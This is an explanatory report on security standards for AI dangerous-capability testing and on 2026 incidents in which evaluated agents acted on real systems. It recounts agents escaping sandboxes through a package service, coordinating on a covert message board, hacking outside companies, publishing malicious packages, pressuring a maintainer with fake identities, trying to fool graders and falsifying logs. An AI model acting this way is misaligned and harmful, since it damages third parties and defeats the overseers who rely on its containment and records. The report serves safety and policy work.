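# Security standards for the infrastructure used to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities

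## What is being contained when a dangerous capability is tested?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and government bodies and independent nonprofits run them too. In some tests, the evaluator asks the model questions and grades its answers. The tests that raise a containment problem mostly use agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can take actions over many steps. Testing whether an agent can hack requires letting it hack something at some point.

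The target in a test should be a dummy system. For larger tests, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. In 2026 several agents acted on real systems instead of dummy ones, and governments began to publish guidance on the test set-up. How strong the set-up should be depends on its parts and what they must keep separate.

### One cyber test from start to finish

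The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, includes a small capture-the-flag game as an example. The flag is a secret string stored somewhere in a computer system, and finding it proves that the player got in.

The evaluator begins with a set of challenges, each consisting of a prompt and some files to copy into the machine that the agent will explore. The two-sentence prompt tells the model it is a capture-the-flag player and asks it to explore the system and find the flag. A program on the evaluator's side sends the prompt to the inference service, the servers that run the model and return its replies. These servers often belong to the model's developer, and the program must then also send a credential, a secret key that identifies the sender.

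The model's reply is only text, so to list the files in a directory it has to write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a particular command. The program reads the request and passes the command to the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which an agent's commands run. The program then returns the output to the model, which replies with its next command. In a longer version of the example, the evaluator caps the exchange at thirty messages and allows three attempts at an answer. When the model submits an answer, a grader (called a scorer in Inspect) checks whether it contains the flag. The log keeps the transcript so that someone can later check how the agent reached its answer and whether it used a route nobody intended.

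The harness is everything around the model that runs, constrains and records the test. It includes any monitor, meaning a program or AI model that watches a run and can flag or stop it. *Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in November 2026, defines a testing harness in much the same way. Elsewhere the Directorate uses "harness" for the planning and tool-use software that makes a model more capable, but the testing sense is the one that matters for containment.

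The agent mostly sits outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, also from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a layout in which the model and the Inspect program both stay outside and Inspect sends commands in. The institute's *Sandboxing* says that a tool's code runs outside too, and only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox happens there. A web-search tool may send no work to the sandbox, in which case switching off the sandbox's network does not disable the search.

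METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, makes the same distinction in Hawk, its platform for running tests. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the program that runs the loop and calls the model as trusted, and the sandbox as untrusted. METR therefore keeps the model credentials and the address of the gateway for model calls out of the sandbox.

A sandbox runs on a real machine, called the host. The sandbox is usually a container, an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The glossary in METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that sharing a kernel matters because code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* draws this contrast to explain why the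 company's sandboxes for coding agents use small virtual machines.

Containment also covers egress, the network traffic leaving an environment. By default, a Hawk sandbox can only look up names inside its own cluster of machines and talk to the other containers of the same test. Any further access must be granted explicitly, for example through an allowlist, which lists permitted destinations and refuses all others. METR's example allowlist contains two hosts that serve Python packages, because an agent that writes code often needs a package source, a server from which to install other people's software. A package source with its own internet connection could provide a transitive path, an indirect route out of an environment through a service that the environment may reach. Network segmentation divides a network into zones so that access to one does not give access to the others. These rules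 do not cover tools such as web search and code execution that model developers run on their own servers, and METR advises evaluators to treat switching one on as granting network access.

Each component matters for a different reason, which is easiest to see by supposing that the agent had taken control of it.

| Component | What control of it would give an agent |
|---|---|
| Inference service | Use of the model with nobody watching, and perhaps the model itself |
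| Harness | The log, the limits and the power to issue further commands |
| Sandbox | Nothing new, since the test already grants this |
| Host | The other sandboxes on the same machine |
| Network gateway | A free choice of destinations |
| Package source | Somewhere to send data, and possibly a transitive path |
| Credentials | Access to services in the evaluator's name |
| Grader | The score |

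### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

Models in public use are trained to refuse harmful requests and are paired with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Safeguards-off testing runs the model without these safeguards to measure its underlying ability.

The reason is a matter of inference. An agent that refuses to attack the target fails the test, and the failure reveals nothing about whether it could have succeeded. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes what a success establishes: the model can do at least this much. That is a lower bound. A failure gives no matching upper bound, because the model may have lacked the skill, or the right tool, or may simply have declined. Evaluators who want to know the worst therefore try to get the best performance they can. The Australian Signals Directorate gives this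 purpose for reducing or disabling safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute gave its cyber agents internet access on similar grounds, to mirror the tools of a real attacker, as it recounts in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). (A test with the safeguards on is also useful, but it answers a different question, about what a member of the public could get out of the product.)

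Evaluators have to set up containment before a run, but they learn how much the agent needed from the run itself. The UK AI Security Institute says it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need, how proficient it will be, and whether it will pursue goals of its own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the institute's May 2026 finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. A boundary that comfortably held the last model may therefore be a poor guide to what the next one needs.

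Removing a model's safeguards for a test also removes a layer of protection. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards to manage the risk of a test. With the built-in safeguards off, managing that risk depends almost entirely on the infrastructure.

### Four things to protect

Evaluators have at least four things to protect when they test a dangerous capability, and the threats come from both inside and outside the test environment, so containment involves more than confining the agent.

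The outside world needs protection from the agent. Hacking a stranger's server is the obvious case but hardly the only one. Three US agencies, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), also mention unauthorised messages to outsiders, financial transactions and the manipulation of physical machinery. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write AI.)

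The evaluator's own systems also need protection from the agent. They are close to it, since an evaluator may run many tests at once on shared machines, next to the services that store results and issue credentials. METR blocks a sandbox from reaching the containers of any other test and the internal addresses of its own infrastructure. When the UK AI Security Institute released its toolkit, the main worry it named was that an agent would damage infrastructure by accident.

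The main thing to protect from outsiders is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without safeguards. An evaluator that calls a developer's inference service never holds the weights, but Inspect also supports models that run on the evaluator's own machines, where the weights could be stolen. Hazardous test material also needs protection: questions about dangerous biology, the correct answers, and the transcripts in which a model without safeguards has answered them. The threat to weights can also come from inside, and NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

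Last, the result needs protection from tampering. A developer may rely partly on these scores when deciding whether to release a model, and they are worthless if the agent can read the answer key or alter the grader. METR suggests putting reference solutions and hidden tests in a container with no network access. According to CSIS, the OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 did so to obtain the test's solutions. Cheating of that sort makes a model look better at the assigned task than it is, though it also demonstrates an ability to break out of the test environment.

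A control that protects one of these can leave another exposed. For example, cutting off network access protects the outside world but not an answer key stored in the same container as the agent.

### Three causes of failure

The most mundane cause is misconfiguration. Somebody sets a control wrongly or never sets it, so the agent doesn't have to do anything clever to get past it. The UK AI Security Institute documents an example. If an evaluator supplies no settings for a sandbox, Inspect generates a file that turns the network off. A custom file replaces the generated one entirely, and the underlying Docker software allows outbound internet access by default. Someone who adds a file only to change a memory limit could therefore enable internet access without noticing.

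An agent can also exceed its scope, meaning the targets, actions and network boundaries permitted in an evaluation, while still pursuing its assigned task. It may use methods or attack targets that the evaluator didn't intend. Vague instructions make this more likely, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling the agent plainly what the task includes and excludes. Isolation alone is a poor remedy because the agent may act out of scope without leaving the isolated environment. METR says its own controls limit where the agent can go, not what it does, and recommends that a person review tool calls live during high-risk runs.

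The remaining cause is an agent that deliberately attacks its boundary. Sometimes the agent is assigned to do this, as when the UK AI Security Institute tests whether agents can escape a sandbox. An attack that nobody asked for is more troubling, and is an example of misalignment, the failure of a model to behave as its developers and users intended. CSIS distinguishes misalignment from danger, since an obedient model can help a criminal and a disobedient one can be harmless. An unrequested attack on a sandbox by a capable model involves both misalignment and danger.

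These causes overlap. The OpenAI models attacked a boundary, but apparently in order to do well on the test, so the case counts as both overreach and attack. NIST, NSA and CISA set motive aside and define a control incident as one in which an agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the operator's policies, controls or security measures. They do not count an agent as the primary cause if it was acting on an outsider's malicious instructions. They also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a misconfiguration can enable overreach or an attack. A near-miss is an occurrence that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, which would presumably include an accidentally open network that no agent used.

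The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar division for monitoring, between mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, although there the mistakes are the AI system's, whereas a misconfiguration is the evaluator's. A particular incident may be hard to classify, but the division is still useful because the remedies differ. Checking the settings will catch an open network, but it will not stop an agent that has found an unknown flaw in correctly configured software. A stronger virtual machine will not stop an agent from emailing a stranger through a connection it was given.

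### What differs between cyber, autonomy and biological tests

In a cyber test, the danger comes from the agent's actions. Commands that work on a dummy server may also work on a real one, so the evaluator has to supply realistic tools and targets while keeping the agent's traffic separate from everyone else's.

Autonomy tests measure how well a system can operate on its own. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), lists abilities of interest that include a system creating copies of itself online and persuading or deceiving people. Containment for such tests has to cover weights, credentials, rented computing power and any channel to a person, because an agent could do damage without exploiting a software flaw.

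Biological and chemical tests often resemble written exams, and the hazard lies mostly in what the model writes. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing multistage laboratory work. Materials and practical skill were still obstacles. If an evaluator runs such a trial, ordinary laboratory safety rules apply to the bench work. For the written tests, a sandbox gives little protection. The evaluator mainly has to control who can read the questions and transcripts, and where copies go.

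## How did containment fail in the 2026 evaluation incidents?

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real people or companies. All three had run the tests without cyber classifiers, and the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks when they took these actions. The cases differed mainly in the agents' internet access. OpenAI had denied its agents direct access, but they found a way around the restriction. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its agents had no access. AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet.

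### OpenAI: a way out through the package service

OpenAI ran tests and training in separate containers, with network rules that varied between workloads. Some had no internet access, while others could browse through a controlled cache or install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the containers fetched packages from a service inside the research network so that they didn't have to contact a public registry. But this service, OpenAI's own installation of JFrog's Artifactory software, could itself reach the internet, and many workloads used the same login for it. Agents without internet access could therefore reach a machine that had it and leave files there for each other.

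The first signs of containment failure came in training runs. On 8 May an agent whose task depended on online files tried and failed to get out through the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service was working as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw both an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Through June, agents kept using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

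On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package service while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to pass messages and access other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

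The activity continued for another week, until the agents' traffic brought the package service down late on 4 July. A second alert sent responders back to the service, and this time they found that somebody had administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt service.

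On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked this direct connection as intended, but the agent bypassed them by going through the package service.

Once outside, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke in by combining login credentials that users had left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several other internal services. They went from initial access to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also used an account on another company's service as a staging post, and took over an application that a customer of the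 cloud company Modal had put online.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had affected its data. The investigation that connected the two events did not start until 19 July, after a further alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. By then agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's cloud clusters. Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and told Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The 19 July alert came eleven days after the agents' second escape and nearly eight weeks after their first.

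### Anthropic and Irregular: a connection nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests and helps Anthropic run them. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day.

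According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection, so the agents didn't have to defeat any boundary to get out. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it until the review.

In the first incident, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the invented company, it found and attacked the real one. This happened in four runs, in which Claude took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to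 get further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic lists several checks that could have helped: testing every internet path before the runs began, watching the logs live, and reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The first looks by far the easiest. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machines would probably have exposed the mistake before any model ran on them.

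Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's first retrospective search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. This raised the count to seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

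### AISI: open access by choice

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the misconfigured access in its partner's environment with the access that AISI's testers granted deliberately. The testers wanted to mirror a real attacker, and AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the agents needed the access to download tools.

The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people. One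 member of the public suspected the code was harmful and opened it in an isolated environment.

AISI's sandbox held throughout. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI's own infrastructure was therefore safe, but the safety of outside systems depended largely on the caution of people outside the institute. Open internet access also undid some of the separation between runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-hosting site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had done much the same through a private service.

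On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring, which was not built to watch the agents, flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test system. The evaluation team began investigating within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the first unsanctioned action had occurred up to three days before the alert.

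Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time of the incident but no longer is. AISI says it had earlier judged the risk of this access acceptable and was too slow to revisit that judgement, although it had new reasons to do so. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its breach, AISI published a post reporting that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The first unsanctioned actions came four days later, by which time Anthropic had halted its own cyber tests.

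Meta may be a fourth organisation on the list. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites, among recent incidents, a Reuters story of 5 August that relayed a report by the news site The Information that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. This account gives the outcome but not the test set-up, so we can't tell from it which control failed.

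### What the later investigations changed

Later accounts of the incidents revise the first ones in ways that matter for containment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released its 37-page report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, released a 91-page analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt based that analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on six days at OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6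 Sol.

OpenAI and CSIS both say the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. If that is right, securing the solutions would have removed only part of the agents' motive, and the scorer needed at least as much protection.

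The two reports also sit awkwardly together on the logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of what they ran. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests. Perhaps the two statements refer to different copies of the log. Even so, an investigator working from those transcripts could not take every line of them at face value. (Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and they acknowledge that a model from the incident was an awkward choice of analyst.)

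Their review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But the most important facts here, who saw which alert and what they decided, come from OpenAI's own account. That account is at least unflattering to OpenAI. According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI had reported in July that models broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown flaw. The August report adds the earlier escape in May and the alert in June.

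In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", saying that Claude had been misled about its surroundings and treated the real internet as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added evidence that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

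The harm also looks worse in the later account. The July account described access to one company's database. According to the September account, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Both accounts are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

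In August AISI could not say when its agents had understood that they were acting on the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for AISI, replayed the incident with simulated tools. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the scope. Left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though Mythos 5 was the worst at justifying itself.

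The experiments were simulations, and the instruction appeared in a summary of the agent's earlier work, where a model may give it less weight than in a prompt. They still cast doubt on an assumption behind the original set-up. AISI had not told its agents to avoid real targets, because it hadn't seemed clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In effect, it was relying on the model's good behaviour as one of its controls. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

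Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. That doubt seems well founded for OpenAI's incident, since its agents found several unknown flaws in the software around them. It is much less persuasive for Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, because ordinary network isolation would have stopped both. Anthropic's agents used an open connection, and AISI's used one that the testers had provided.

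The lack of the usual safeguards also made a difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and system prompt of its public product. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The tests needed the safeguards off, but these results give some idea of how much protection the containment had to provide in their place.

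### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended network access | No direct internet; packages from an internal service, and controlled browsing for some workloads | None | Open internet |
| Actual access | Internet, by way of the package service | Internet, through a misconfigured environment | Open internet |
| What failed | The package service provided a way out, and staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert | Neither company checked the connection or watched the runs live | The testers set no limits on destinations and had no live monitoring of the agents |
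| Who noticed | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI's security monitoring later picked up related activity | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | AISI's general security monitoring |
| How long it took | Eight days from the start of the intrusion | About three months for the earliest incident in the July account; about seven for the January one | Up to three days |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face, and users of two other services | Three organisations in the July account, and third parties in the January incident | AISI found no resulting harm, but agents targeted real people |

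All three organisations have since tightened both network access and monitoring.

### Was the common failure a lack of monitoring?

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has argued that the common failure in these incidents was a lack of monitoring. Anthropic's case fits his argument best. Each of its runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, plenty of time for a person or program watching live to step in. AISI's case also fits fairly well, since AISI itself concluded that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

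OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, and a tool raised the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The responders understood what the agents were doing, but they had no rule that made this sufficient reason to stop, and no one to decide that it was. After the crash late on 4 July, they treated the problem mainly as a set of flaws to fix, and the tests were running again on 7 July.

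Martin's view has some support here as well. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on its internal coding agents and mostly did not cover research workloads like these. OpenAI says the version it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI already had a much earlier warning, and a second one would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

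A monitor can also examine an attack and fail to flag it. When Anthropic ran its new monitors over the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning after the run missed the PyPI incident, because they too accepted Claude's argument that it was in a simulation.

Martin's claim covers all three cases if "monitoring" includes the duty and the authority to stop a run. It then explains why the incidents lasted as long as they did, but not how the agents got out. In each case, the agents could reach more of the internet than their task required. OpenAI had overlooked an indirect route, Anthropic and Irregular had left a direct one open, and AISI had decided not to restrict access. This excess access seems the better candidate for the common failure, because even quick detection leaves time for harm. The malicious package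 on PyPI was online for about an hour, roughly as long as AISI took to shut down its runs after the alert, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

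## Which written standards and guidance already apply?

None of the guidance written specifically for this infrastructure is legally binding, and most of it was published after the July incidents. Five documents matter most. Anthropic, three US agencies and the Australian Signals Directorate have each told evaluators how to contain their tests. AISI has described how it thinks best practice should develop, and an international network of government institutes has published advice on measuring capabilities well. Two older frameworks, from the research institutes RAND and RUSI, instead address the risk that somebody steals the model or leaks what the test revealed.

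### Who wrote the guidance, and for whom

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya, had finished its first best-practice document by late July 2026. The document is written for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop. AISI's summary, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), lists four topics: defining a test's purpose and choosing suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and running and logging the tests. Good logs help with later incident investigations, but all four topics concern the quality of the measurement. An evaluator could follow the guidance on all of them and still run tests on machines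 with an open internet connection. AISI published the summary on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, and the network planned to pay particular attention to agents in its next round.

Anthropic's practices followed on 31 August and are the most specific of the five. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. They apply in full wherever such a partner runs cyber tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. Customers who use the ordinary, safeguarded models are exempt. No law requires partners to follow the practices, but Anthropic decides who gets early access to its models, and it resumed external cyber tests only with the practices in place. A partner that refused would presumably not get access. The practices' main weakness is that they cover only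 cyber tests of one company's models. Anthropic says it will extend them beyond evaluations, starting with partners who have access to Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

The US document applies more widely but has less force. NIST, which writes technical standards, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST's contribution came from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that it is meant especially for unreleased models and models with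 reduced safeguards. Covering training matters because the first escapes at OpenAI happened in training runs, which a rule about evaluations alone would not have covered.

The document is mostly about handling incidents. One of its ten practices covers the design of the test environment, in ten short items. Most of those items carry a reference code from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, so a security team can match them to controls it already has. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, before any of the summer's disclosures. It lists future work, including an update of NIST's standard guide to incident response and a clearer division of responsibility among those who develop, deploy and use a model.

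The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published its guidance on 12 November. The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise a test and answer for its risks, such as chief information security officers, but it is also for technical teams. It covers tests of cyber capability and trials of agents that an organisation wants to use in its own cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk cases, where the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where somebody has reduced the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use. Of the five documents, this one is the most likely to reach a company that is trying out a security agent for the first time and may never have heard of METR or AISI.

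AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is the least prescriptive of these documents. In September the British prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems, and AISI published the paper on 12 October in response. AISI argues that capabilities have outpaced several risk management practices and that dangers now appear during development itself. AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements. It hopes to help establish best practice with developers, which could later inform formal technical standards.

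The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published material that evaluators can use now. Its Engineering Playbook, released in June, describes a complete evaluation platform in five layers. One layer, Isolate, matches the strength of containment to the risk of the work. AISI has published an account of its response to its own incident, hoping that others will find it useful. Before restarting its riskiest tests, it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. AISI made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and describes them as a first phase.

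Related legal duties cover whether to test models and whom to give access, but not how to run the tests securely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the rules in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out dangerous-capability evaluations and adversarial testing. A code of practice commits the companies that sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including versions without safeguards where appropriate. European rules can therefore lead a company to run the kind of test that went wrong in July, while the five documents on how to run such a test remain voluntary.

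### What the documents require

The table covers the three documents that give operators direct instructions on containment. The Australian column lists the Directorate's headline actions and themes.

| Requirement | NIST, NSA and CISA | Australian Signals Directorate | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default network access | Limited, by strict allowlist where possible, through a monitored gateway | Work out in advance how agents could misuse it | None except to the model itself; exceptions case by case |
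| Isolation | Single-use infrastructure where possible; agents communicate only through intended channels | A controlled environment that contains unexpected activity | A hardened sandbox |
| Credentials | Only the access that the task needs | Limited permissions; short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly | Keys for the model stay outside the environment |
| Scope instructions | State the task's scope and restrictions clearly | Do not rely solely on prompts | Every prompt states targets, permitted actions and network boundaries |
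| Monitoring | Watch for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | A key consideration, with human oversight | Continuous, covering the model's thinking, actions and network activity |
| Shutdown | Mechanisms to block, contain or stop agents rapidly | Test emergency procedures; operators can isolate systems or stop the test | The monitor alerts a person and ends the run |
| Checks before a run | Attack the controls, using people and AI systems, before relying on them | Threat modelling | Verify the configuration every time; have the model try to escape; confirm that the task is solvable |
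| Outside review | Partner with independent auditors and evaluators | Not among the key actions | Not among the practices |

All three largely agree on the basics. They want agents to have no more access than they need, and somebody to watch the run and be able to stop it. Their advice on prompts is also compatible. The US agencies and Anthropic want clear instructions, and the Directorate warns against depending on them. The replays of AISI's incident support both positions, since an explicit instruction not to attack sharply reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them.

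Anthropic also recommends wording a boundary as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a description, such as "You do not have internet access". An order applies however the network is configured. A description can turn out to be false, as it did in Anthropic's own tests, and the agent then has a reason to doubt that anything it encounters is real.

The largest difference is in network access. Anthropic starts from no connection except to the model, and anyone who wants more access must work out with Anthropic whether a monitor could reliably detect and stop a run that strays. The US agencies start from a list of permitted destinations. This difference matters for a case like OpenAI's package service, which the agents could not have reached under Anthropic's default. An engineer would probably put an internal package service on an allowlist, and that list would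 satisfy the wording of the US item on network access. Another US item calls for operators to map and restrict unauthorised communication across internal and external systems. Following it should have caught the problem, but that depends on somebody tracing where each permitted service can itself connect.

Anthropic's default also takes more work, because many tasks need packages that the evaluator has to supply some other way. It still seems the better starting point for most cyber tests, since forgetting a permission breaks the test instead of leaving a route open.

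Some requirements appear in only one of the three columns, and the incidents suggest that they belong in the other two as well. Only the US agencies tell operators to limit communication between agents. OpenAI's agents built a message board, and one of AISI's left public notes inviting others to cooperate. The US document also includes a practice on verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents escaped again minutes after midnight.

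Only Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that a task can be solved. This matters for security as well as test quality, because agents that cannot complete a task tend to look for another way. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the OpenAI agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible.

The US agencies and Anthropic both want the controls attacked before anyone depends on them, but they differ slightly on who should do it. Anthropic wants the model under test to try, under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it should stop and report it. The US agencies want both people and AI systems to try, but allow AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. They list using AI attackers against critical systems as future work. Neither document specifies how many attempts to make or what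 failure rate is low enough to proceed.

Hardly any of the requirements in the table set a measurable threshold. Credentials should be "short-lived", but no document gives a number of hours. A sandbox should be "hardened", which could mean an ordinary container with a few settings changed or a virtual machine on a dedicated computer. Operators should be able to stop an agent "rapidly", but an auditor could not tell from the US text whether the hour AISI needed to end its runs would comply.

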